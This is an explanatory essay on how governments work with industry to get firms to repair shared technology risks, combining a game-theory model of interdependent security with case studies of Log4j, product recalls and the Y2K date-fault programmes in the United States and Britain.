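# How governments work with industry on shared technology risks

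## Why do firms leave a shared technology risk unrepaired?

A shared technology risk is a danger from a technology that many firms use or make, where one firm's failure can harm others. Private companies usually own the faulty systems, so a government that wants them repaired has to get the owners to do most of the repairs. Governments sometimes order them to, but have often relied on persuasion, public money and repair programmes run jointly with industry. The best-known case is the response to the year 2000 date fault (Y2K), in which software that stored years as two digits could misread 2000 as 1900. Similar arrangements exist in software security, chemicals, aviation, telecommunications and medicine, and governments have recently begun to make them with the developers of advanced AI.

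Log4j is free code that Java programs use to record their activity, and programmers had built it into thousands of other software packages. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in it that gave an attacker a high degree of control over the machine. The US government had set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents, and the board's first inquiry, *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), found that every organisation running one of those packages was at risk and that nobody had a list of where the code was. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

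A contaminated supply chain works in much the same way. In early November 2025 Nestlé detected traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin that causes vomiting, in samples from a Dutch infant formula factory. Nestlé said, in Swissinfo's *Infant formula recall*, that it took until just before Christmas to link the toxin to an oil blend used in formula at several of its plants. Danone, Lactalis and others recalled products too, and the French agriculture ministry traced the contaminated oil used by several manufacturers to a single Chinese supplier. *Analysis of cereulide incident reveals persistent challenges in infant formula* (Whitworth, 2026) reports 144 suspected and confirmed patients in ten countries. The true number may be higher because limited surveillance made cases hard to identify, according to *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products*, an assessment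 by the EU's disease control agency, ECDC.

In the third example, the firms share a risk without being physically connected. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued more than 200 recalls of toys and other children's products, most of them because of lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) found that manufacturers that had recalled nothing still had Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys about 25 percent lower than in earlier years. Parents apparently avoided careful and careless manufacturers alike because they could not tell them apart.

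### Why each firm holds back

In all three cases many firms had something to lose, yet they had not dealt with the danger beforehand. One reason is that a firm weighs the cost of a repair against its own expected loss, and much of the harm falls on other people. The gap between the buyer's benefit and the total benefit can be very wide, as with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot see which cars carry it, so it also deters theft of cars without it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites an estimate that the owners who pay for the device receive less than 10 percent of the total benefit.

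The same example shows free riding, which means benefiting from others' precautions without paying for one's own. A driver without LoJack gets some of the protection for free. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models this with two players who each choose how much protection to buy, where either one's protection shields both. When the benefit is half the size of the cost parameter, each player buys a third of full protection, because each expects the other to buy some. A player who expected no help would buy half. Both would be better off if both bought half.

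Even firms with good incentives may leave a risk unrepaired because they do not know it exists or cannot find it. Many firms that wanted to fix Log4j could not find it in their own systems because it was inside products they had bought. The Cyber Safety Review Board also concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, when the feature behind it was added to the code. The volunteers who maintained Log4j had no resources for such a review.

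Firms may also fear legal consequences. A firm that tells its customers about a fault may give a future plaintiff proof that it knew. If competitors meet to agree on a repair timetable, or jointly stop buying from a supplier that misses it, competition authorities may take this for collusion. Reporting a fault can also be risky. Press reports suggested that the Chinese government had punished Alibaba over how it reported the Log4j vulnerability. The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm this, but worried that such stories would deter other researchers from coming forward. It is hard to say how much repair these fears prevent, because firms that keep quiet rarely record why.

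Even a well-informed firm with no legal worries may hold back because it doubts that other firms will act. This last reason is the least obvious and has the clearest theory behind it.

### Two firms that can harm each other

Kunreuther and Heal built their model, published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003, around airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. An airline that screened every bag it checked in could still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that did not.

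In a model with two identical firms, each decides whether to pay *c* for protection without knowing what the other will do. An unprotected firm has a chance *p* of causing its own failure, and protection removes that chance completely. If its partner is unprotected, there is also a chance *q* that the partner's fault spreads to it, whether or not the firm has protected itself. Either way the loss is *L*, and a firm can suffer it only once.

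With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 1,000, a firm's expected costs are these:

| Situation | Expected cost to the firm | If *c* = 185 | If *c* = 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both protect | *c* | 185 | 230 |
| Only this firm protects | *c* + *qL* | 285 | 330 |
| Only the other firm protects | *pL* | 200 | 200 |
| Neither protects | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* | 280 | 280 |

The bottom row includes the factor (1 − *p*) because the partner's fault matters only if the firm has not already ruined itself.

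If the other firm protects, protection costs *c* and going without it costs *pL*, so the firm protects if *c* is below *pL*, which is 200. If the other firm does not protect, the firm compares *c* + *qL* with *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* and, after cancelling terms, protects only if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 180. The threshold is lower because the firm pays the full cost of protection but may suffer the loss anyway.

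A cost of 185 falls between the two thresholds. If both firms protect, each pays 185 and neither has a reason to stop. If neither protects, each expects to lose 280, but neither wants to protect first because protecting alone costs 285. Both outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria, in game theory), although the second is much worse for both firms. Economists call this a coordination problem. Credible assurance that the other firm will protect is enough to solve it, without payments or penalties.

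When protection costs each firm 230, assurance that the other will protect is no longer enough. Both firms would still be better off protecting, since each would pay 230 instead of the 280 it bears when neither does. But a firm whose partner protects can drop its own protection and pay 200, saving 30, and a firm whose partner does not protect saves 50 by not protecting either. Neither firm therefore protects, which is the prisoner's dilemma. With these figures, it arises at every cost between 200 and 280. Below 180 a firm protects whatever the other does, and above 280 protection is not worth its price even if both firms pay for it.

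A subsidy can make protection worthwhile for both firms. If protection costs 230, a subsidy above 30 is enough for a firm whose partner protects, and a subsidy above 50 is enough whatever the partner does. The two firms need not receive the same amount. If one receives slightly more than 50, it will protect regardless, and the other, seeing this, needs only slightly more than 30. If protection costs 185, one firm needs just over 5 to protect regardless, and the other will then protect without a subsidy.

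With more than two firms, the incentive to act depends on how the fault spreads. A bag can blow up only one aircraft, so with ten airlines, each poses only a small danger to any other, and Kunreuther and Heal put the lower threshold at 180.9, almost unchanged. A computer virus can reach every machine on the network. Their formula for that case gives a lower threshold of about 77 for ten computers and about 1 for fifty, so an owner who expects no one else to act has almost no reason to act. Unprotected firms also matter more on a network. At a cost of 185, an airline still gains by screening when six of the other nine do not, whereas on the computer network one unprotected machine makes protection not worth buying for all the others. Assurance on a network therefore has to cover practically everyone, which is hard to achieve through a voluntary programme.

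### What a government can offer

The right remedy depends on the obstacle. Information and persuasion help when a firm has misjudged its own risk. If a firm believes *p* is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, it expects its own failure to cost it 100 on average, so it will not spend 185 to prevent that failure, whatever its partner does. In the Log4j case, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a running list of affected products, so firms knew where to look.

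In the 185 case, the cheap remedy is to assure each firm that the others will protect themselves. Published progress reports or independent inspections can provide that assurance, as can a trade association that makes protection a condition of membership. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association, IATA, could have required baggage screening, with members refusing transfer bags from airlines that did not comply. Such an agreement is also a joint refusal to deal with a competitor, so firms may need a safe harbour, a legal protection for those that share information or act in good faith under stated conditions. A safe harbour does not repair the risk itself, but without one firms may not dare to give each other the assurances they need.

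When protection costs 230, a firm will repair only if something changes its costs. A subsidy or a fine of the same size can do this, but the government pays the subsidy whenever a firm repairs and collects the fine only when a firm doesn't. Joint repair can lower the cost of protection, *c*, itself. If firms share a test laboratory or a common fix and *c* falls from 230 to 190, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem, and assurance that the others will repair can be enough to persuade each firm to do the same. Coordinated remediation, meaning repair by many firms to a common plan, timetable or standard, often both lowers the cost and lets each firm see the others' progress.

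Binding rules work in both cases. When protection costs 185, each firm is better off if all must comply, so it would be rational for firms to ask for a rule. At 230, they also gain from a rule that binds everyone, but each would like an exemption for itself, so enforcement matters much more. Governments could also make firms liable for the harm they pass on. On the figures above, a liable firm would protect at any cost below (*p* + *q*)*L*, or 300. However, the source of the harm can be hard to prove. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had destroyed flight 103 and where it had come from.

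Firms may also act before a rule exists if they expect one to follow should voluntary action fail. The Log4j response combined several of these instruments within weeks. CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw and advised private firms. The Federal Trade Commission then said it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002) argue for a broadly similar mix of regulation, insurance and third-party inspection in their policy paper *Interdependent Security*.

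A government choosing among these instruments rarely knows whether the cost is 185 or 230. The firms know more accurately, but they have good reason to report the higher figure if a subsidy is available.

### Where the model stops

The model assumes two identical firms with known probabilities, whereas a real fault may be shared by thousands of firms, none of which has found it. Some of the simplifications are harmless. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the analysis to firms that differ and give conditions under which a change by some of them tips the others into changing too, so a programme might concentrate on a few influential companies. The model also holds *q* fixed, but it can vary. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) adds an attacker who picks his targets, so one defender's strong security sends him to another. Part of an apparent reduction in the shared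 risk may then be a transfer of it.

The assumption that probabilities are known matters more. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players must together pay enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players are unsure where the threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even when they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. If this holds for firms, assurance will be harder to give for a new and poorly understood danger than the 185 case suggests.

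The model also leaves out competition for market share. Suppose a firm that skips protection can use the money or time it saves to take customers from its partner. If protection costs 185, an advantage worth more than 15 makes skipping the better choice even when the partner protects, and the easy case becomes the hard one. The toy recalls suggest that competition may also have the opposite effect, since a maker that loses sales over a rival's lead paint has a reason to want that rival inspected.

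Precautions by others can discourage a firm from taking its own. If everyone else has had a perfectly effective vaccine against a disease that spreads only between people, the last person gains nothing from having it. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) finds similar situations in computer networks, where every additional protected user makes the whole network safer but can reduce the incentive for others to protect themselves. In those situations, telling the remaining firms that most others have finished could give them less reason to act. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) criticizes this line of research because most of it assumes that firms decide separately, when in practice they do cooperate.

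### How to tell whether a programme worked

Theory can predict which instrument ought to work in which case, but whether a given programme did work depends on its additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. The model shows why additionality can be small. A firm whose repair costs 150 is below both thresholds and will make the repair anyway. A subsidy to that firm therefore produces no additional repair, although the firm will take the money and the official report will include the repair.

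Suppose that 1,000 firms have the same fault and 200 of them join a voluntary programme, which firms may join or leave without legal penalty. A year later, 160 of the members (80 percent) have repaired their systems, as have 320 of the 800 firms that stayed out (40 percent). A careful analyst would credit the programme with only 80 of the members' repairs, because the other 80 would have happened at the outsiders' rate, although the organisers might claim all 160.

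Both figures may be far too high, because firms that join such schemes tend to have technical staff and a worried board. If 140 of the 200 members would have repaired their systems without the programme (the counterfactual), then only 20 firms made repairs because of it (its additionality). The other 60 in the careful analyst's figure are a selection effect, a misleading difference that arises because firms that join already differ from those that do not.

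Nobody observes the 140, so researchers have to estimate it. The best way is to choose at random which firms get the programme, so that the two groups differ only by chance. Governments rarely allow this when they think the danger is urgent. Researchers usually instead compare members with non-members of similar size and past record, or check whether members were already improving faster before they joined. These methods remove only the differences that researchers thought to measure.

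Interdependence between firms can also make a programme look less effective than it was. If 40 of the 320 repairs by outsiders happened because members insisted that their suppliers fix the fault too, the programme brought about 60 repairs in all. Comparing members with outsiders would leave out those 40 and also count them as evidence that firms make enough repairs without the programme.

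## How did governments get firms to repair the year 2000 date fault?

For decades, programmers had written years with two digits to save memory. In 2000, a benefits system that subtracted a birth year of 40 from 00 would give a sixty-year-old an age of minus 40. Leap years could also cause errors, because 2000 had a 29 February and 1900 did not. The New York Review of Books explained that a computer that confused the two years might reject that date or the 366th day of the year, in December.

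The obvious repair was to find every two-digit year and widen it to four digits, which was simple but tedious because dates sat in obscure places in all sorts of programs. A quicker method, windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them. With a pivot year of 30, for instance, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. If a company uses a pivot of 30 and its supplier uses 50, the number 40 means 1940 in the company's program and 2040 in the supplier's. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gave this mismatch as one way repaired systems could still go wrong.

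For most of the programme, firms greatly overestimated the risk from chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of these chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

Even a firm that had repaired all its own systems depended on others. A bank needed electricity and telephones, the telephone company needed electricity, and all of them needed suppliers that could deliver.

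### Why firms were slow and said little

By 1997 most large companies seem to have known about the fault. Congressman John Dingell had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to report on their progress. He saw that companies were well aware of the fault and doing a lot of work on it, but had made troublingly little progress in many areas. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1997), he could not tell whether this was because managers were inattentive, conversion was expensive or companies were competing for the best experts. Most of the SEC's staff thought the work was moving quickly enough.

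In February 1999, with ten months left, the Senate Special Committee complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that boardrooms still widely believed Y2K was strictly a technical problem that did not need executives' attention. Technicians could find faulty dates, but they needed executives to postpone other projects or demand answers from suppliers. The committee also noted that some companies had left Y2K out of their March 1998 filings to investors on the premise that it was no material threat to their business.

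Firms that took the fault seriously often kept quiet about it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained why in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), drawing on *The Journey to Y2K*, the March 2000 final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Competition law and the habit of competing made working together "difficult, if not inconceivable" for many companies. They also feared liability for statements about whether a product could handle the new dates or how they had tested it, and legal worries kept them from describing their own readiness.

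Many firms in 1998 could probably have given one another the assurance that solves the coordination problem in the two-firm model, but they feared that doing so might expose them to lawsuits. Not sharing information also led to duplicated work, since two hospitals with the same monitor each had to find out separately whether it would fail.

### The President's Council

President Clinton created the Council in February 1998 and put John Koskinen in charge. Koskinen told reporters that he had spent three years as deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before the president asked him to come back (Koskinen, 1998, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*).

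Koskinen could rely on orders to get the federal government's own computers repaired. OMB had demanded quarterly progress reports since May 1997, and a House subcommittee graded the agencies. The Department of Energy told GAO that the grades got senior managers' attention. In May 1997, only 21 percent of the most important systems at the 24 largest departments and agencies were ready for 2000. By December 1999, OMB put the figure at 99.9 percent.

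The Senate committee thought there was too little time to regulate private firms from the top down, except in industries that already had strong regulators, such as finance. Small chemical producers had no such regulator. Firms' readiness also changed so fast that most published information about it was already out of date.

In spring 1998 GAO urged the Council to work sector by sector, in partnership with private organisations. The Council set up more than 25 working groups, each under one or more federal agencies, and through them formed partnerships with over 250 organisations. The Department of Energy worked with the electricity industry's reliability council, the Department of Transportation with the airlines' association, and the SEC with the securities industry's association. Trade associations already had their members' addresses and usually their trust, so the agencies did not have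 to approach thousands of firms one at a time.

Koskinen also asked all the independent regulatory agencies to join the Council, although he recalled that they usually like to keep their freedom of action (Koskinen, 2020). The SEC was in charge of the finance group, so the programme carried some regulatory threat. A securities firm knew that if it ignored a friendly request, the same agency could later make a firmer one.

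In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen described how he and the National Governors Association invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting. Governors who had a coordinator then learned who it was, and those who had none quickly appointed one, because nobody wanted to look unprepared. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the fault, only to ask at every senior staff meeting, "how are we doing on Y2K?"

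The working groups gathered information on each sector's progress, much of it from industry surveys, and the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion published quarterly summaries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* records, for example, that in late March 1999 the telecommunications regulator said it was "guardedly optimistic" about the networks and the American Hospital Association released a survey of hospitals. Announcing its second summary on 21 April, the Council said key sectors were making progress but had substantial work left. After the fourth and last summary, Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*.

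These summaries gave firms some of the assurance they lacked, but it was imperfect. Much of it came from trade associations that had asked their own members about their progress, and a firm that was behind had an obvious reason to give an optimistic answer.

The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran a website that listed medical devices and linked to the makers' statements about them, so a hospital could look up a device instead of testing it. The site received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. Software companies also began to sell tools that automated part of the repair, and OMB told GAO that these tools had removed the worry about a shortage of programmers. In the model's terms, both the website and the tools lowered the cost of protection, *c*.

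Small firms were harder to reach. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, contacted about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers directly, which it had never done before. Even so, by mid-February 2000 its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. The agency traced most of these claims to providers that had not upgraded their systems.

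The Council's last job was to monitor the date change through an Information Coordination Center with a staff of about 175 to 200. Eleven private organisations reported to the centre on critical sectors such as electricity and telecommunications. It treated every sector as green, or working normally, unless someone reported a problem serious enough to change the rating to yellow or red. Its staff kept watch around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). The centre could not repair anything, but senior officials from many agencies were in the building in case a sector failed. The Senate committee thought the centre had done its job despite a late start and trouble in a December rehearsal.

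### The pressure behind the persuasion

The Council had little leverage over private firms, but Congress had more. Congressional committees held over 100 hearings on Y2K within four years. The Senate committee alone held 35, covering electricity, health care, transport and other sectors in turn, which gave industries that expected to testify a reason to make progress they could report. The committee also wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies, asking about their preparations and making clear that Congress was watching. The committee judged that the letters helped to move responsibility from technical staff to top management, a shift it called "a crucial factor" in the outcome. It was assessing its own work, but the claim is plausible, because technical staff would usually tell the chief executive about a letter from a senator before answering it.

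Regulators also used securities law. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about material risks. SEC staff had issued bulletins saying that these included Y2K, but the filings of March 1998 were disappointing. Senator Robert Bennett, who later chaired the Senate committee, had introduced a bill to make public companies disclose their Y2K preparations in detail. The SEC responded by clarifying that existing anti-fraud law covered Y2K disclosures, and it later took action against broker-dealers that had failed to report their readiness. A broker-dealer that truthfully reported being behind had met its duty to report, although its customers would then have had good reason to leave.

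Industries also began to check one another. Telecommunications companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed the telecommunications companies, and the power industry assessed both. The Senate Special Committee argued that once industries started publishing these assessments, it became clear that each had to look beyond itself. These checks were probably more reliable than surveys by an industry's own association, because a bank whose telephones might fail had a strong reason to ask hard questions. Within industries, trade associations tracked their members' progress, which gave each firm a reason to avoid coming last.

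Some firms needed little pressure from government. The Senate Special Committee reported that by February 1999 AT&T had raised its estimate of its repair costs from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Six institutions, including Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan, together expected to spend over $2.4 billion. Companies of this size stood to lose a great deal if their own systems failed, so they would presumably have done much of this work without a President's Council. The programme probably made more difference among smaller firms, and in getting large firms to share what they had learned.

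Fear of lawsuits may have been as strong a motive as any of this. Jamie Love, a consumer advocate, told Democracy Now! in *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* that the prospect of being sued had probably prompted some of the repairs. This put Congress in an awkward position, because the same fear was keeping firms silent.

### Two laws on liability

Congress first addressed companies' silence about Y2K. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. *105th Congress Public Law 271* lists the act's purposes as promoting the free exchange of readiness information, helping consumers, small businesses and local governments respond, and setting uniform legal principles for such exchanges.

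The safe harbour gave companies some protection against lawsuits over statements they made in good faith, such as a mistaken assurance to customers that a product would work. It gave them no new protection against lawsuits over the product itself, and it did not cover companies that knowingly lied.

The Act also gave firms a limited exemption from competition law so that competitors could exchange test results and work on repairs together. The exemption did not cover agreements to fix prices, divide markets or boycott anyone. A trade association could therefore use it to help a slow member but not to organise a refusal to deal with that member, the sanction that Kunreuther and Heal suggested for airlines that do not screen bags.

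According to the Council, firms disclosed more after the Act. Several large telephone companies said they would share information with smaller ones that asked. Electricity industry leaders began holding regional conferences for local distributors, where they discussed problems with embedded chips and ways to test for them. These examples fit the Act's purpose but do not prove that it had an effect, because firms would probably have disclosed more as the deadline approached anyway.

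The Y2K Act of July 1999 limited lawsuits over the failures themselves. Some legal experts had predicted up to $1 trillion in legal costs and damages. The Act made plaintiffs wait 90 days before suing and restricted class actions, in which many plaintiffs sue together, according to IT World Canada. The delay was meant to give suppliers time to fix the fault. Firms could still be held liable, and the Act did not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death.

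The Y2K Act made it a little cheaper for firms to wait for a complaint, which could have weakened their motive to repair. But it became law less than six months before the date change, too late to alter many repair plans. GAO later counted fewer than 100 Y2K lawsuits, and parties invoked the Act in only 18 of them. The low number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the law worked, because there were few serious failures to sue over.

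### Britain's Action 2000

The British government gave much of the work to Action 2000, a private-sector company it set up to warn small and medium-sized businesses. It chose that form so that businesses would see Action 2000 as independent of both ministers and the computer industry. The chairman, Don Cruickshank, had worked in business and been a prominent regulator. According to the official account, the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), Action 2000 could hire quickly and argue openly with officials. This caused some friction with government departments, which took time to manage.

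The company's role soon grew to cover essential services. The accountants Ernst & Young first mapped the national infrastructure for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. They identified 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones that essential services depended on. No British government had tried to make such a map before. Officials could use it to see which organisations they needed to worry about, so they did not have to treat every firm alike.

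Action 2000 then brought the providers of these services together in the National Infrastructure Forum. Each sector had a "Responsible Body", often its regulator, which commissioned an independent assessment of the firms in it. Sectors could choose their own method, but all had to meet a common benchmark. Action 2000 published the results as colours, with blue as the target. Blue meant that the assessors had found no risk of material disruption, though some risk could still have existed.

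In water and sewerage, for example, the regulator, Ofwat, commissioned three studies from independent engineering consultants. The engineers sent questionnaires, visited sites, examined documents, questioned operating staff and watched tests. They looked at the repairs, contingency plans and suppliers. In October 1998 they rated the whole industry in Great Britain amber. By June 1999 they had rated all of it blue, and a follow-up survey in September confirmed the rating.

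Action 2000 advertised each sector's state of readiness in national newspapers from April 1999. It also warned members of the forum that it would name individual organisations that fell short, a principle it called "granularity". The UK Government thought this was effective because no organisation wanted to be the only one in its sector publicly seen to be behind.

The British ratings could give more assurance than the American summaries because an outsider had checked the work. A supermarket that saw a blue rating for electricity could spend its money on its own tills and warehouses instead of generators. But in the last months of 1999, private companies resisted Action 2000's requests to publish more, so Action 2000 itself sponsored a page of readiness statements and helpline numbers in 600 regional and local newspapers.

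Some departments at first doubted that they could do much with private firms, because they lacked the legal power to demand information or action. The government concluded that Action 2000 had achieved a great deal without such powers. Action 2000 itself had none, but the regulators of water, energy and telecommunications companies did, and they took part. The British experience is therefore better evidence for persuasion with regulators involved than for persuasion alone.

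Small firms had no such regulator. Action 2000 reached them through advertising, a telephone service, regional staff and free advice, while the government separately funded training grants. Action 2000 also ran a National Mentoring Scheme and Pledge 2000, which got large and small companies to work together on weak points in their supply chains. Such schemes rely partly on self-interest, because a small supplier's failure could stop a large manufacturer's production line. According to the official account, businesses act only if they see a benefit or a risk to themselves, and innovative ones are likely to act sooner, so the message should be aimed at the least prepared.

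Cooperation also saved money in small ways. A British defence medical agency checked its devices jointly with the Scottish health service and the Canadian military's medical authority, and they published the results for others to use. The agency estimated its own saving at £250,000.

### Countries that started late

A well-prepared country could still suffer if foreign airports, banks or telephone networks failed. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of the delegates "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries came to the second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all of them had a serious national effort under way.

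Between the two meetings, in February 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) opened in Washington under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank. It had no authority over any government. It mainly passed on information, so that a country starting in 1999 could use tools and test results that others had spent years producing. The Senate committee believed that this had probably helped late starters to catch up. It also thought that forecasters had underestimated the role of multinational companies, which repaired their own plants abroad and strongly influenced their host countries' preparations.

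Some of the catching up was superficial. Many countries and organisations set their computers' clocks back, which let them claim to be ready while they put off the real repair.

### Who paid

Organisations never agreed on a way to count the cost. Many just multiplied their lines of code by a dollar. The Senate committee collected estimates from the Commerce Department, the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC), and others, and they differ widely:

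| Estimate by | Covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| OMB | US federal government | $8.34 billion |

The federal figure is the most reliable. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported that in December 1999 OMB put it at $8.4 billion. That is about 8 percent of the Commerce Department's total, or about 4 percent of Gartner's highest estimate. Firms must have paid most of the rest, although state and local governments also had systems to repair.

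Federal money did not pay for firms' repairs either. Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency Y2K funds, with $1.1 billion for defence and $2.25 billion for other departments and agencies. What the government spent on getting private firms to act went mostly on staff, meetings, websites and telephone lines. British departments likewise paid to repair their own systems. The Ministry of Defence spent around £150 million, and the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, spent £30 million to avoid a failure that it thought might cost up to ten times as much.

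The spending totals probably overstate what Y2K cost the economy. Much of the money came out of existing computing budgets, and the Commerce Department pointed out that some of it paid for new equipment that firms would have bought later anyway. This may also help explain why firms paid without a subsidy, since replacing an old system fixed the date fault and gave them a better system.

### What the officials credited

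GAO, the Senate committee and the British government each published an account of why the date change had gone well. GAO credited congressional oversight, central leadership, partnerships, good communication, and the steps agencies took to find staff and money. It based these lessons on a meeting with 22 people from government and the private sector, documents from other official bodies, and formal submissions from 9 of the 24 largest departments and agencies. It did not check whether the agencies' lessons were valid. GAO had published more than 160 reports and testimonies on Y2K, and said agencies had embraced its recommendations almost universally.

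The Senate committee gave most credit to the level of effort, the sharing of information, and firms' attention to suppliers and contingency plans. It praised the President's Council for its partnerships and the Disclosure Act for making information easier to share. Bennett had introduced the Senate bill that became the Act, so he was partly judging his own work.

The British account emphasised independent assessment, public disclosure of the results and the independence of Action 2000 more than the others did. Every government department reviewed its own programme for the account, and members of the forum's steering group gave their views. It is the most self-critical of the three accounts. Departments complained that committees overlapped and that a standard questionnaire left no room to explain their particular problems, and the quality of their answers varied.

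All three accounts describe the attention of senior managers as very important. Their agreement is some evidence that it mattered, since the two countries ran quite different programmes. But people who had run or overseen the work wrote all three, and none compared firms that took part with similar firms that did not. The British water industry moved from amber to blue under inspection, but it also had a deadline that nobody could postpone. By 2 January 2000, US federal officials had already called the rollover "a major managerial accomplishment" and well worth the billions spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000).

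## Did the year 2000 programmes prevent failures?

Computers around the world had few serious failures on 1 January 2000. This is consistent with both a grave danger that the repair programmes removed and a danger that was always small. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the United States or Britain without the repairs, so the low number of failures there is weak evidence of whether the programmes worked. Better evidence comes from places that made few repairs or made them late, and from tests of the equipment itself.

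People who argue about Y2K also tend to treat three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether repairing it in advance was worth the cost, and whether governments caused repairs that firms would not otherwise have made. A real fault may not justify the amount spent on repairing it, and firms may make a worthwhile repair without government help.

### The case for waiting

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) made the fullest case against the programmes in *The Y2K scare*, arguing that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thought there was enough evidence by mid-1999 to justify fix on failure, which means repairing a system only after it has gone wrong. He made an exception for the few systems that an organisation cannot do without and has to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system.

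Italy was his main example. *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that an Italian official apologised for "starting this a little late" when the country launched its programme. The body in charge first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs inadequate. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious disruption. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

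Quiggin's other main evidence was that 1999 had been quiet. Forecasters had predicted failures on 1 January and 9 September of that year, and both dates passed without incident. Many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, also began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate was that there would be none in 2000, even without further repairs.

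That last step isn't justified. A count of zero is statistically compatible with an expected count of about three, and on Gartner's proportions, three in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. One of those could be a national payment system. Firms had also already repaired many systems, which would have kept the 1999 count down. The quiet year is much better evidence against the predictions of general collapse, because if they had been right, the unprepared organisations should have had many failures.

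Quiggin also explained why so few people argued for fixing systems only after they failed. A manager who recommended this would gain little if it saved money, and would take the blame if anything broke. A manager who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the checks had worked. Quiggin thought lawsuits made this worse, since jurors have little sympathy for a company that knowingly accepted a risk. He suggested giving someone the official job of arguing the sceptical side, as the Catholic Church once did with its devil's advocate.

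The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, part of a study of the US Air Force, supports him on incentives. Technical staff told the researchers that senior leaders would not accept any risk. One unit spent months going through its inventory and checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000. Another recalled the auditors' position as "If it's got power, check it." The Y2K Act of 1999, which limited lawsuits over date failures, may have added to the pressure. One of its defences required organisations to show a good-faith effort to prevent the failure, and Air Force staff feared that someone could later accuse them of not trying everything.

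Such incentives may also explain why the corporations and governments that championed precaution against Y2K routinely opposed it for environmental dangers such as global warming, a contrast that *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) pointed out.

Quiggin was less convincing when he claimed that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale, partly because their legal systems rely on lawsuits. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, and Sweden ranked highest at $318. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

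### Why did the late starters escape?

Italy's quiet New Year surprised many people who had run the programmes. Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K, said in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts." She and her colleagues had several possible explanations.

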